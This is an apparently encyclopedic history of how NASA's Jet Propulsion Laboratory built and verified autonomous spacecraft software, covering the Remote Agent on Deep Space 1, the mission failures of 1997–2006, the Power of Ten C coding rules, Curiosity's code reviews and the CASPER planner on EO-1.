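# How NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory came to build and verify autonomous spacecraft software

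## Cheaper missions and the first AI to command a spacecraft, to 1999

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, designs and operates robotic spacecraft for NASA, including the Mars rovers and the Cassini Saturn orbiter. Since the 1990s, its engineers have worked on onboard autonomy, which is software that lets a spacecraft choose or reschedule actions without waiting for instructions from Earth. They have also worked on the related problem of showing that flight software, the programs on a spacecraft's own computers, works as it should.

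Caltech researchers founded JPL in 1936, and the university has run it ever since, for NASA from 1958. JPL is a federally funded research and development center. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these as contractor-operated centers for long-term research needs that an agency's own staff and ordinary contractors could not meet as well. JPL is NASA's only one, according to Aviation Week. The Ames Research Center in Moffett Field, California, which shared the early work on autonomy, is part of NASA itself. NASA (2026) plans to hold a competition for the next contract to run JPL when Caltech's expires on 30 September 2028.

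A radio signal takes four hours or more to travel to the outer solar system and back, so nobody on Earth can steer a spacecraft there in real time. Operators instead send a command sequence, a list of commands for the spacecraft to carry out at set times. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes how this worked in the 1990s. A team decided what to observe and when, turned the plan into dozens or hundreds of commands, often tested them on a simulator, and sent them up as one unit. If something failed that the onboard software could not repair, the spacecraft dropped the sequence and entered safe mode, running a minimum of hardware while it waited for instructions, for weeks if necessary. The spacecraft survived but missed the observations planned for that time.

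That routine needed many skilled people, and NASA's budgets were falling. Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator from 1992 to 2001, responded with a policy called "faster, better, cheaper." NASA would fly more missions, make them smaller and quicker to build, and accept more risk on each because losing one would matter less. Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000) reports that Goldin told the Senate about 146 payloads worth $18 billion in eight years, with all but 10 missions successful. By then JPL had lost two missions at Mars, both in 1999, and Goldin conceded that he had "pushed too hard."

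Small spacecraft also needed new technology, and the first science team to fly any of it would bear the cost and the risk. NASA set up the New Millennium Program to take that risk on flights made solely to test the technology. According to JPL's *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Reports*, even if a new device failed and caused the loss of the spacecraft, the mission need not count as a failure, provided engineers could work out why the device had failed.

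Richard Doyle, of JPL's autonomy program, argued for onboard autonomy in a 1997 conference talk, largely on the grounds of cost. He cited estimates that it could cut the cost of mission operations by as much as 60%. Savings on commanding alone could reach $14 million a year for an orbiter that maps a planet and $30 million a year for a tour with many flybys. The software had yet to fly, and Doyle warned that such savings "will impress no one" if the cost of developing it used them up. He also set dates for progress. By 2000, NASA spacecraft would have shown that they could plan their activities, carry them out and resolve faults without help from the ground. By 2005, a significant part of the data sent back would be data that onboard software had picked out as interesting, beyond simple matches to what scientists had asked for.

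### How the Remote Agent worked

The Remote Agent tested the first forecast. JPL and Ames built it together and flew it on Deep Space 1, the first New Millennium mission. The spacecraft launched on 24 October 1998 with 12 technologies to try out, including an ion engine and a system that navigated by photographing asteroids.

The Remote Agent grew out of work on Cassini. Cassini's engine burn at Saturn had to succeed without help from Earth, so the spacecraft's designers wrote software that could switch to a backup engine and restart the sequence. They tailored the software to that one maneuver, and it could not write a new sequence. In 1995 a joint JPL and Ames team used the same Saturn arrival as its test problem. In simulation, the team's prototype made its own plan and replanned through a wide variety of failures, some of them unintended errors in the simulator. That result earned the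 Remote Agent a place on Deep Space 1, at first as part of the main flight software. In March 1997 the project overhauled that software, basing it on the Mars Pathfinder mission's code, and reduced the Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. In *Remote Agent Experiment*, Bernard, Gamble and colleagues put the cost from prototype to flight at $8 million.

Douglas Bernard of JPL managed the work, with Pandu Nayak of Ames as deputy, and programmers at Ames wrote much of the code. The planner built on an earlier scheduling system by Nicola Muscettola of Ames. Nayak and Brian Williams, also at Ames, developed the fault-diagnosis system, Livingstone. Erann Gat of JPL developed the language in which the team programmed the third part, the executive. Tech Briefs credits 13 people at JPL, 18 at Ames and one at Carnegie Mellon University, but its list omits Muscettola.

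Operators gave this software goals instead of timed commands. For the flight they gave it only two goals, to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

The planner turned the goals into a schedule using a model, a set of rules about what each activity required and excluded. Fixing the spacecraft's position required pictures of certain asteroids, so the planner queried the navigation software for targets and added an activity to photograph them. The camera had to point at the asteroid, so the planner added a turn. The rules didn't allow pictures during thrusting, so the planner had to schedule thrusting for another time, and thrusting drew 2,416 watts from a limited power supply. The planner kept adding activities and constraints until the plan was complete, backtracking whenever it hit a dead end. Producing a plan of 15 to 25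 activities took 50 to 90 minutes on the spacecraft's 20-megahertz processor.

The executive carried out the plan. It broke each activity into individual commands, passed them to the ordinary flight software and monitored the results. Unlike a command sequence, which fixes a time for every command, the plan allowed ranges of times, and the executive started an activity once its conditions held. The executive also kept a table of locks on conditions that tasks needed, such as a certain switch being on. If the switch went off, the executive interrupted the tasks that relied on it and tried to turn it back on.

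Livingstone inferred the state of the hardware. Its model gave each component a few possible modes. A switch, for example, could be on, off, stuck on or stuck off, and an "unknown" mode covered failures nobody had foreseen. Livingstone tracked every command and predicted the sensor readings that should follow. When the actual readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that would explain them, and used the same model to find the repair that would use the fewest resources.

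If, for example, the camera's power switch does not respond, Livingstone recommends a retry or a reset, and the executive sends the command. Each activity has some slack for this, so the plan continues if the repair works. If every repair fails, the executive discards the plan, puts the spacecraft in a standby state and requests a new plan that treats the switch as broken. Except during a few critical maneuvers, a conventional spacecraft usually had to wait for people on Earth to deal with a fault like this.

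### Testing and the off switch

Engineers can rehearse a fixed sequence before they send it. The Remote Agent could produce plans that nobody had seen, and far too many of them to try. The best testbeds, which used spare flight hardware, ran no faster than real time, and the rest of the project needed them too; on one of them the team managed 10 tests in four weeks. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe the solution as a pyramid. The interface between the Remote Agent and the flight software was the same on every testbed, so results from a crude simulator should hold on a better one. The team ran the widest range of faults on the fast, crude machines and the likeliest faults on a middle tier. It kept the best hardware for the expected course of the flight and a few safety checks. Bernard and colleagues give the main counts:

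| Testbed | Make-up | Speed | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX workstations | The team's own simulators | 35 times real time | About 269 planner tests, repeated for six releases |
| "Babybed" | PowerPC processor, the team's own simulators | 7 times real time | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| "Papabed" | Flight processor, official project simulators | Real time | 10, run once |
| "Hotbench" | Flight processor, spare flight hardware | Real time | 10, repeated for two releases |
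| Deep Space 1 testbed | Flight processor, spare flight hardware | Real time | 2, on the final release |

This scheme missed some of the planner's failures. In early 1999, after the formal tests had ended, the team kept finding cases in which the planner ran out of time while searching for a plan. The team had assumed in its tests that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. The test generator covered every pair of parameter values, but one of the failures depended on a combination of three. The team had no time to redo the whole suite, so it worked out by hand the 25 moments at which the structure of a plan would change. It then tested 88 of the 172,800 possible starting times, all at or around those moments. The planner would still fail for about 0.5% of starting times, so the team wrote a contingency procedure.

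By then, fixing bugs had become risky because every fix changed a program that had already passed its tests, and the machines were too slow to repeat them. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. It often chose to fly with a known bug and adjust the scenario to avoid it.

The project could accept all this because a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, would disable the Remote Agent completely. Before then, the Remote Agent could do harm only by using too much memory, processor time or radio bandwidth, or by issuing a bad command. The team ran a script that deliberately overused those resources, and had the engineers for each subsystem read through the commands from the rehearsals. The mission could also succeed even if the Remote Agent failed, because its success criteria required only three of the six technologies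 in the Remote Agent's group.

### Five days in May

Deep Space 1 went into safe mode on 6 May 1999, before the Remote Agent experiment had started. Recovery took about a week and an asteroid encounter was due in July, so the project gave the experiment only one week. The team skipped a 12-hour warm-up that would have used a plan from the ground and began with the two-day test.

At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, telemetry confirmed that the test had begun, nearly 120 million kilometers from Earth. JPL announced that day that artificial intelligence was in primary command of a spacecraft for the first time. Almost immediately, the planner began to backtrack more than it had in the final rehearsal the day before. The spacecraft held a different file of asteroid targets from the one on the testbed, so the rehearsal had tested a different problem from the one in flight. The planner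 still produced a correct plan, which Bernard and colleagues reasonably count as evidence of robustness.

The team then simulated the first of four failures, using false sensor readings to make the camera appear stuck on. Attempts to repair it failed, as the team intended, so the planner produced a new plan that left the camera on. The spacecraft turned to its asteroids, took pictures and started the ion engine.

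Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday the team realized that the engine had not shut down on schedule. The executive was blocked, but the spacecraft was healthy and the rest of the Remote Agent was still running. The engineers used low-level commands to gather information and then stopped the experiment, with an estimated 70% of its objectives met. By late afternoon they had traced the fault to a race condition, an error that appears only when concurrent tasks run in a particular order. They wrote a patch, and overnight they designed and tested a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives.

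On Wednesday the project approved the new scenario and decided not to send the patch. The patch had been tested for one night, and the bug had appeared once in thousands of runs, so leaving the bug in place seemed less risky.

During the second run, on Friday 21 May, a message about the ion engine never reached the Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state became wrong. Bernard and colleagues never established why the message was lost. The error did no harm, and the software completed the list of objectives by handling the other three simulated failures: an electronics unit that needed a reset, a faulty sensor and a stuck thruster.

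JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) does not mention the lost message, and credits the Remote Agent with supplying the clues to its own bug. The technical report states more plainly that engineers diagnosed the fault from telemetry. The 100% figure is weak evidence of reliability, because the objectives were abilities to demonstrate, such as making a plan on board or replanning after a failure. Two unplanned software problems turned up in about 35 hours of operation. Doyle's forecast for 2000 came true early, but only as a demonstration. These abilities became routine only with later onboard planners.

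### The race condition

Two years earlier, a verification group at Ames had found the same error in another part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes both errors.

The 1997 case concerned a task that compared the executive's table of locks with a database of what was currently true on the spacecraft. When nothing had changed, the task went to sleep to save processor time. Any change to the table or the database counted as an event, which raised a counter and woke the task if it was asleep. Reduced to essentials, the task ran this loop:

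```
repeat forever:
    compare the table with the database; repair any mismatch
    if the event counter has not changed:
        sleep until the next event
```

The counter was there to catch events that arrived while the task was busy. In one particular order of steps, it did not:

1. The task compares the table with the database and finds no mismatch.
2. It checks the counter, finds no new event and is about to sleep.
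3. The processor switches to other work. Something changes on the spacecraft, the counter goes up and a wake-up signal goes out. The task is not yet asleep, so the signal has no effect.
4. The processor returns to the task, which is already past the check. It goes to sleep.

The mismatch then goes unnoticed, at least until another event wakes the task. The Ames group proposed putting the check and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

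In flight, the first of two tasks checked for an event from the second, slept if there was none, and replied when one arrived. The second task would send nothing more until it received that reply. When an event arrived after the first task had checked but before it went to sleep, the first task missed it and never replied. Each task was then waiting for the other, a deadlock that stopped the plan with the engine still on.

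The gap is so short that a test hits it only by chance, and more than 300 hours of system-level testing at JPL never did. Model checking removes the element of chance because a computer explores every state that a simplified model of the program can reach, including every order in which the tasks can run. If a state breaks a stated rule, the computer prints the steps that led to it. The Ames group used a model checker called SPIN, whose author, Gerard Holzmann, later moved to JPL.

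SPIN could not process LISP, the language of the Remote Agent, and the full program had too many states to explore. So in April and May 1997 the group rewrote the relevant part by hand, reducing about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line model with only a few tasks and conditions. They used SPIN to check two rules. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it must eventually stop. SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, in 20 seconds at most.

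Modeling the program took about 12 person-weeks, and checking the model with SPIN took about one week more. The check found five errors, four of them concurrency errors and the fifth a harmless inefficiency. The Remote Agent's programmers agreed that testing would probably have missed them. That seems a good result for the effort, but the group had simplified the program by judgment, without proving that the model preserved every error in the original. The five errors were real, but the simplification may have removed others before SPIN could find them.

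None of this kept the error off the spacecraft. The 1997 study was a trial of the method, without the mandate or the staff to cover the whole executive. After it ended, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight. Havelund and colleagues note that the Remote Agent flew as an experiment and did not have to meet the testing standards for JPL's regular flight software, so the deadlock is limited evidence about that software. The Remote Agent's formal tests had concentrated on the models of the spacecraft and exercised the executive's code only as a side effect.

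After the deadlock, the Ames group tested whether its tools could have caught it. On the day of the second run, they obtained the executive's source code without being told where the fault was. Half the group read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. The other half modeled these in Java over the weekend and ran the model through Java PathFinder, which the group had written to translate Java programs for SPIN, and they found the deadlock by Sunday. The exercise was not entirely blind, because they had heard that the failure involved a handshake between two processes, and people in both halves recognized the pattern from 1997. Once they knew where to look, they took about two hours to extract a model small enough to check.

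Bernard and colleagues came to favor formal checking for the Remote Agent's executive and other general-purpose parts. They wrote that it would be expensive, but that several missions could share the cost because those parts stay the same from one mission to the next.

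## Mission failures and the rules for reliable code, 1997 to 2014

JPL lost a few days of an experiment to the Remote Agent's deadlock. Over the following decade, faults in conventional, non-AI software, and in the way people prepared and used it, did far more damage to JPL's Mars missions. These failures led JPL to set strict rules for writing flight software and to check much more of it by machine.

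### Pathfinder's resets

Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and its computer soon began resetting itself. Each reset preserved the data already collected but ended that day's activities. In *What really happened on Mars?* (1997), Glenn Reeves, who had led the mission's software team, traced the resets to a priority inversion, in which an urgent task ends up waiting for less urgent ones.

The computer switched between many tasks, and a task with a higher priority could interrupt one with a lower priority. Eight times a second, the computer exchanged data with its instruments and other devices. A scheduling task set up each exchange, and a distribution task passed on the results. Both had very high priorities, while the task for the weather instrument had one of the lowest. The weather task and the distribution task shared a lock, which only one task could hold at a time. The resets happened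 as follows:

1. The weather task took the lock. Before it could release the lock, tasks of medium priority interrupted it.
2. The distribution task needed the lock to pass on new weather data, so it had to wait.
3. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task could not finish and release the lock.
4. The scheduling task started the next cycle, found that the distribution task had not finished, and reset the computer.

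Lui Sha, Raj Rajkumar and John Lehoczky had published a remedy, priority inheritance, in 1990. A task that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. Wind River, which supplied Pathfinder's operating system, offered this as an option but left it off by default because it slowed the system down. JPL's engineers had turned it on for other critical locks but missed this one, which was inside the operating system's code. After the resets began, they repeatedly ran the same activities in the laboratory with a tracing tool on, and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours. They fixed it by changing one setting. Because that setting applied to every lock of the same kind, they tested its effect on the rest of the software before sending the change to Mars.

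The engineers had seen the problem before landing, but they could not repeat it and went back to work on the landing software. Their tests before launch only went up to the highest data rates they expected, and the real rates on Mars were higher. Reeves defends the decision to postpone the problem, because the team had designed the spacecraft to recover from resets. That seems fair, since the resets delayed the mission's work but did not endanger the spacecraft.

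### The losses of 1999

Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander failed within about ten weeks of each other in late 1999. JPL managed and navigated both spacecraft. Lockheed Martin built them and ran their daily operations from Denver.

Climate Orbiter used spinning wheels to control which way it faced. Sunlight pushed on its single, off-center solar panel, which made the wheels gradually speed up, and the spacecraft fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so a program on the ground calculated the size of the push for JPL's navigators. The specification required the result in newton-seconds, but the program gave it in pound-seconds. The navigators therefore underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected.

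Climate Orbiter was supposed to pass 226 km above Mars on arrival. In the last week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was down to 110 km. The spacecraft could survive as low as 80 km. A later calculation with the correct units put the actual altitude at 57 km. The spacecraft was not heard from after 23 September.

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) named the wrong units as the root cause and listed eight contributing causes, most of them failures of process. Nobody appeared to have tested the ground program from end to end. For the first four months its files had formatting errors, so the navigators worked from emails about when the thrusters had fired. Within a week of receiving usable files, in April 1999, they noticed that something was wrong. They reported it by email instead of through JPL's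 formal anomaly-reporting system, and nobody resolved it. The spacecraft's own computer was making the same calculation in the correct units and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed a final course correction that might have saved the mission, but they had not prepared for one.

Polar Lander disappeared during its descent on 3 December. The jolt of unfolding its legs during the descent could make the touchdown sensors give a brief false signal, which the software stored. When the software began to use the sensors, about 40 meters above the ground, it would have treated the lander as already down and shut off the engines. The programmers had no requirement to clear false signals first. Engineers had also wired the sensors incorrectly for the system test, and they did not repeat the test after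 correcting the wiring.

The Los Angeles Times article *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported that this flaw was "almost certainly" the cause and that the lander would have hit the ground at about 80 km/h. The evidence is indirect because the lander sent no data during its descent. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, JPL's review board also considered other explanations plausible, including a loss of control and a landing surface too rough for the lander's design.

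The boards did not reject "faster, better, cheaper" outright. In its second report (NASA, 2000), the Climate Orbiter board credited the policy with producing more missions in less time, but found that some projects had cut cost and schedule until the risk became unacceptable. On Climate Orbiter, JPL had exercised "virtually no" oversight of Lockheed Martin's work on the spacecraft's subsystems. The board wanted to keep the policy but make mission success the first priority.

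A separate panel under Tom Young, a former Lockheed Martin executive, compared the failures with missions that had worked under the same policy. Warwick reported for Flightglobal that the panel found the two lost missions had been underfunded by about 30% from the start and had inexperienced managers. Deep Space 1 also had an inexperienced manager and too little margin, but senior JPL managers stepped in, reduced the mission's scope and delayed the launch. This comparison is better evidence against how JPL ran the 1999 missions than against cheap missions in general.

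### Spirit and Mars Global Surveyor

The rover Spirit landed in January 2004 and stopped communicating on its 18th sol, or Martian day. *Establishing Flight Software Reliability* (Groce, Havelund and colleagues, 2014) describes the cause. Spirit kept its data as files in flash memory, which retains its contents without power. Each time the computer started, the file system reserved working memory in proportion to the number of files, including deleted ones. Files from the landing and 18 sols of work eventually required more memory than the rover had. This caused a fatal error, and the computer restarted and hit the same error again.

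Spirit could not shut down properly at night, so its battery was running low. On sol 21, JPL's engineers commanded the rover to start without the flash file system. They recovered as much data as they could, reformatted the memory and returned the rover to work. Groce and colleagues do not count the failure as a bug in the strict sense. The file system and the rest of the flight software each worked as described, but the engineers had not tested them enough to understand how they would behave together.

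JPL lost contact with Mars Global Surveyor, which had orbited Mars since 1997, in November 2006. A NASA review board traced the loss to an update five months earlier. Operators had meant to change where the main antenna would point in an emergency, but they wrote the update to the wrong memory address. The mistake corrupted the antenna setting and disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn. After a routine command to move the panels, the spacecraft went into an emergency mode and turned one of its batteries toward the Sun. That battery overheated, both batteries ran down, and the spacecraft could not report the problem because its antenna was pointing the wrong way. The board found that the operators had followed their procedures, which were not good enough to catch the mistake.

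### The Laboratory for Reliable Software

By the time Spirit landed, JPL had a group working on such problems. In May 2003, JPL (2003) announced that Gerard Holzmann, who wrote SPIN, had joined its new Laboratory for Reliable Software from Bell Labs, where he had directed research on computing principles. The laboratory would study ways to ensure the quality of critical software, from early design to monitoring on board highly autonomous spacecraft. JPL's engineers already used SPIN, and Holzmann said he was attracted by their problems, which he called "some of the most difficult software challenges on the planet."

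The announcement does not mention the lost missions, but the laboratory's later work drew directly on past failures. Holzmann and Rajeev Joshi developed a way to model-check C programs by running the code itself. Joshi also worked on proving a file system correct, and Alex Groce worked with Holzmann and Joshi on automated testing. Klaus Havelund, who had taken part in the Ames study of the Remote Agent, worked on checking records of program runs against written specifications.

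### Ten rules for C

Most organizations that write critical software have coding guidelines, often with more than a hundred rules. In 2006, Holzmann, in *The Power of Ten*, argued that such guidelines have little effect, because programmers do not remember them and tools cannot check them. He proposed ten rules for C, the language of most JPL flight software:

1. Use only simple control flow, without "goto" jumps or recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions.
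2. Give every loop a fixed upper limit that a tool can prove.
3. Do not allocate memory dynamically after the program has initialized.
4. Keep every function short enough to print on one page, or about 60 lines.
5. Include an average of at least two assertions per function. An assertion is a check for a condition that should never occur.
6. Make data accessible to as little of the program as possible.
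7. Check the values that functions return and the parameters they receive.
8. Use the preprocessor, which rewrites code before compilation, only to include files and define simple macros.
9. Restrict pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses, to one level, and do not use pointers to functions.
10. Compile with all warnings on from the first day, run a static analyzer daily, and allow no warnings. A static analyzer searches code for errors without running it.

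The limit on loops prevents runaway code. A program might, for example, follow a chain of records in which each record holds the address of the next. If an error makes the chain circular, the first loop below never ends:

```c
while (p != NULL) {
    p = p->next;
}

for (i = 0; i < MAX_RECORDS && p != NULL; i++) {
    p = p->next;
}
```

The second loop stops after `MAX_RECORDS` steps, whatever the state of the chain. A static analyzer can confirm this from the source code, as long as nothing inside the loop changes `i` or the limit.

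The rule on memory prevents a program from asking for more memory than the computer has, and from using memory that it has already given up:

```c
table = malloc(n_files * sizeof(Entry));   /* grows with the number of files */

static Entry table[MAX_FILES];             /* size fixed at compilation */
```

A tool can search for calls such as `malloc` outside the initialization code. The ban on recursion also lets the tool calculate the most memory that nested function calls could use. Spirit's file system had this kind of memory problem, but it reserved its memory at startup, so the rule as written might have allowed it. The laboratory went further in the file system it built after Spirit's failure, fixing all memory use in advance.

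Assertions catch a bad value before it can cause damage elsewhere:

```c
if (!c_assert(speed >= 0)) {
    return ERROR;
}
```

Here the function stops and reports an error if the speed is negative. A tool can count the assertions and reject any that it can prove will never fail, so programmers cannot meet the quota with empty checks.

These ten rules then became part of a JPL-wide standard. Projects had previously written their own rules. Curiosity's project had 82 in 2006, and a JPL software platform for several missions had 141. JPL (2009) replaced such lists with 31 rules in four levels, plus two further levels for software on which lives depend. The standard combined the ten rules with guidelines from the car industry and relaxed some of them. For example, it allowed two levels of pointers and asked for one assertion in each function of more than ten lines. Experts from elsewhere in JPL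 had to approve any exception to a mandatory rule.

The standard also covered programs with many concurrent tasks, which neither of its main sources had addressed. It prohibited programmers from using fixed delays to coordinate tasks, because this relies on a guess about how long another task will take. According to the standard, race conditions from such guesses had put spacecraft in danger. It recommended that tasks exchange messages instead of sharing data under locks. That advice alone would not have prevented Pathfinder's resets, because the lock that caused them was part of the operating system's message service.

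The laboratory chose the rules by studying software anomalies on earlier missions. It kept only rules that addressed a known risk and that tools could check, which limits what they can do. They apply mainly to flight software, while Climate Orbiter's error was in a ground program. A tool that checks code against the rules also cannot find a missing requirement, as on Polar Lander, or stop an operator from sending an update to the wrong address.

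### Securing Curiosity's code

The rover Curiosity, which landed in August 2012, was the first large test of this approach. Its mission used a few million lines of code, more than all earlier Mars missions by all countries combined. The code ran as 120 parallel tasks. All of the flight software had to meet the 31 rules, and everyone who wrote or maintained it had to pass an exam on them. The project replaced the assertion requirement for individual functions with an overall target of 2% of the code, and reached 2.26%. Unlike teams on earlier missions, Curiosity's team left assertions on after testing, so a failed assertion would by default put the spacecraft into a safe state.

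Every night, four static analyzers searched the latest version of the code for errors. The team used four because each found errors that the others missed. Scrub, a program developed at the laboratory, collected the results alongside comments from human reviewers. The programmer responsible for each part of the code had to answer every item by agreeing to a change, disagreeing or asking for discussion. The reviewers then held one meeting per review to settle what remained. This let them concentrate on design, where people do better than tools, and examine critical parts several times.

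In 145 reviews between 2008 and 2012, the team dealt with about 10,000 comments from people and 30,000 from tools. About 84% led to changes in the code, and the rate was almost the same for both sources. Programmers disagreed with 12.3% of the comments, and the final review overruled them in a third of those cases. The rules required programmers to rewrite code even when a tool's warning was false, so the 84% does not measure how many comments identified real errors.

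The team also used SPIN to look for race conditions in critical parts of the code, including the file system and the program that chose which of the rover's two computers took control at startup. For the largest part, a data-management module of about 45,000 lines, engineers wrote a model of about 1,600 lines by hand. For smaller parts, a tool called Modex extracted models from the C code automatically. In most cases these checks found concurrency errors, which the team could fix.

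NASA's rules prevented Holzmann from publishing flight code, so he demonstrated the method on a published algorithm for a queue that several tasks share. The algorithm's designers had supplied a four-page proof of correctness. Researchers later spent months checking the proof with a theorem prover and found that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. Modex and SPIN took about 12 seconds to find an error that let one task take the same item from the queue twice.

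Both of the rover's computers ran during the landing. The backup ran a simpler version of the landing program, called "second chance," and would have taken over if the main computer failed. Running identical software on both would have protected the rover against a hardware failure, but a bug could have stopped both computers. The main computer completed the landing without the backup taking over.

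### What worked on the file systems

Spirit's failure and other problems had convinced JPL's engineers not to rely on commercial file systems for critical data. The laboratory wrote its own, and Groce and colleagues tried a wide range of methods to verify them. A flash file system is hard to get right because it can write small pages of memory but can erase only larger blocks. It must therefore keep moving data around, without losing any if the computer resets halfway through.

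A mathematical proof would have given the strongest assurance. In about three months with a theorem prover, the laboratory proved more than 230 theorems, but together they showed only that the design of one directory-creating function was partly correct. Requirements and hardware behavior kept changing, and even a complete proof of the design would have left the C code to verify. An Australian group proved an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C correct in those years, so such a proof was possible, but a flight project did not have the time and staff for it.

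Tools for verifying code automatically did little better. The team tried several on a 50-line function that tidied up file names. Two produced no result. A third verified the function for names of up to six characters, but ran for 24 hours or more without finishing on longer ones.

Random testing had been a stopgap, but it worked much better than the team expected. A program generated random file operations, ran them on both JPL's file system and a Linux one, and compared the results. Any unintended difference meant an error in at least one of the two. The program also simulated resets and hardware faults. It could run a million tests overnight and exposed more than 200 faults, some of which appeared only in very rare conditions.

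The team later switched to SPIN, which ran the real code, recorded the states it reached and went back to try other operations from them. Even with a very small memory, the file system had trillions of possible states, so SPIN could find errors but could not prove there were none. Random testing was sometimes better in the first hour, but after three hours it had covered at most 65% of a simplified set of memory states, while SPIN had covered all the states known to be reachable.

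Another tool computed inputs to make the program take each possible path. The team first had it generate contents for the flash memory. In 13 days it produced 79,548 versions, none of which the file system could open. When the team had it generate file operations instead, it quickly found an arithmetic error that could make the program write past the end of its memory. Random testing and SPIN had missed this error because the team had limited them to file sizes that seemed reasonable.

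Over four months, changes to the test program introduced faults that made it miss basic errors. The team noticed only because other tests found those errors. Groce and colleagues suggest tracking how many different paths through the code the tests cover, since a sudden drop may mean that the tests are broken.

These methods suited the file systems because the team could compare one file system with another. Curiosity's flight software as a whole had nothing similar to compare it with, and early versions were so fragile that they were hard to run at all. To help test the flight software, the laboratory built LogScope, which checked the rover's event records against rules that engineers had written. One rule required every command to produce exactly one report of success and no report of failure. Test engineers adopted LogScope for some of Curiosity's tests.

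The laboratory was still testing Curiosity's file systems in December 2013, more than a year after the landing. Holzmann later left JPL for Nimble Research, a software-analysis firm, and it is unclear whether the laboratory still exists under its old name. The public edition of JPL's C coding standard dates from March 2009 and calls for a review at least every five years, so JPL's programmers may now follow different rules from the 31 that governed Curiosity.

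## Autonomy in long missions, 2003 to 2023

While the Laboratory for Reliable Software worked on conventional code, another JPL group, led by Steve Chien, prepared the first onboard planner to run a spacecraft for years. The Remote Agent had controlled Deep Space 1 for less than two days in total. Chien's Autonomous Sciencecraft began as a six-month demonstration on NASA's Earth Observing One (EO-1) satellite and was used from 2004 to 2017.

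EO-1 suited a risky experiment. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which managed it, had launched it in 2000 to test new cameras, and by January 2002 it had met all its original goals. It also had two processors, and the autonomy software ran on the data recorder's processor rather than the main computer's.

### From an image to a new observation

EO-1's Hyperion camera recorded each scene in 220 bands of visible and infrared light. The spacecraft's second processor ran at 12 megahertz and could handle only 12 of those bands, and only for part of each scene. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes detection software limited to simple calculations for each pixel.

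Fresh lava shines strongly in the infrared, so the software marked pixels whose infrared readings crossed set thresholds. It then compared the number of marked pixels with the number in an earlier image of the same place. Volcanic activity typically filled 5 to 30 pixels out of about 262,000. An ice detector from Arizona State University sorted pixels into snow, water, ice and land and tracked the ratio of ice to water. The University of Arizona's flood detector compared the area of water with that in an earlier image, though clouds or heavy smoke could make it fail. A separate check for clouds used six of the 12 bands.

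Depending on the result, the satellite could delete the image, send all of it to Earth or send only the pixels of interest. The software could also give the planner a new goal, such as photographing the volcano again. JPL's *New Software on NASA Spacecraft Monitors Active Volcano* describes an early success in which the software detected heat from the lava lake on Mount Erebus in Antarctica and scheduled more pictures. Analyzing an image and responding took about an hour, according to Tech Briefs. The satellite could not take the next picture until it passed over the target again, but JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* still puts the reaction time at hours, compared with days for ground planning.

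### How CASPER repaired its schedule

The planner was called CASPER, for Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning. The Remote Agent's planner had built each plan as a single batch. CASPER kept one plan going and repaired it whenever something changed:

1. It added the new observation at a time when the satellite would pass over the target, along with the turns, calibration images and other activities that the observation required.
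2. It checked the plan against limits on power, data storage and pointing. Two observations might together need more power than the satellite had, for example, which counted as a conflict.
3. It chose one conflict and one way to fix it, such as moving or deleting an activity.
4. It updated the plan and checked again, until no conflicts remained.

Memory was the tightest limit. A week's observations came to about 7,800 activities, and a plan with all of them in full detail would have needed 224 megabytes, but CASPER had only 32. It therefore planned in detail only about six hours ahead, kept later observations in outline and erased activities once they were over.

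A commercial program, the Spacecraft Command Language, was the executive. It expanded each activity into commands and checked them before passing them to the satellite's original flight software, which had its own fault protection. People on the ground still managed the wheels that turned the satellite and calculated when it would pass over each target.

### Testing a planner with billions of cases

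Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, put safety ahead of science because they could tolerate losing an image but not endangering a satellite that had cost over $100 million. Engineers for each subsystem listed ways the software could do harm, and the team built in safeguards at as many levels as it could. For example, the Hyperion camera could not stay on for more than 19 minutes without overheating. Operators checked that every command to turn it on had a matching command to turn it off, and CASPER scheduled the two together. If the camera still stayed on too long, the executive would switch it off, and if that failed, the fault protection would.

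The team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from CASPER's model of the satellite. This kept CASPER and the executive consistent, but both could then miss a mistake in the model.

Each test simulated seven days of operations. Trying just one normal and one faulty value for every parameter, in every combination, would have taken more than 68 billion tests of a few hours each. The team instead started from a typical week and gave each parameter a normal value, a wider acceptable range and extreme values. An image normally lasted about 8 seconds, for instance, and the extremes were 0 and 60. There were three sets of tests:

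- **Baseline tests** used the typical week with the expected values, so that the team could easily trace any error.
- **Stochastic tests** drew values at random from a bell curve around the normal value, with about 95% inside the acceptable range. By changing the curve, the team could also make extreme values more common.
- **Environmental tests** varied the results of activities as well, and could introduce a fault at any moment.

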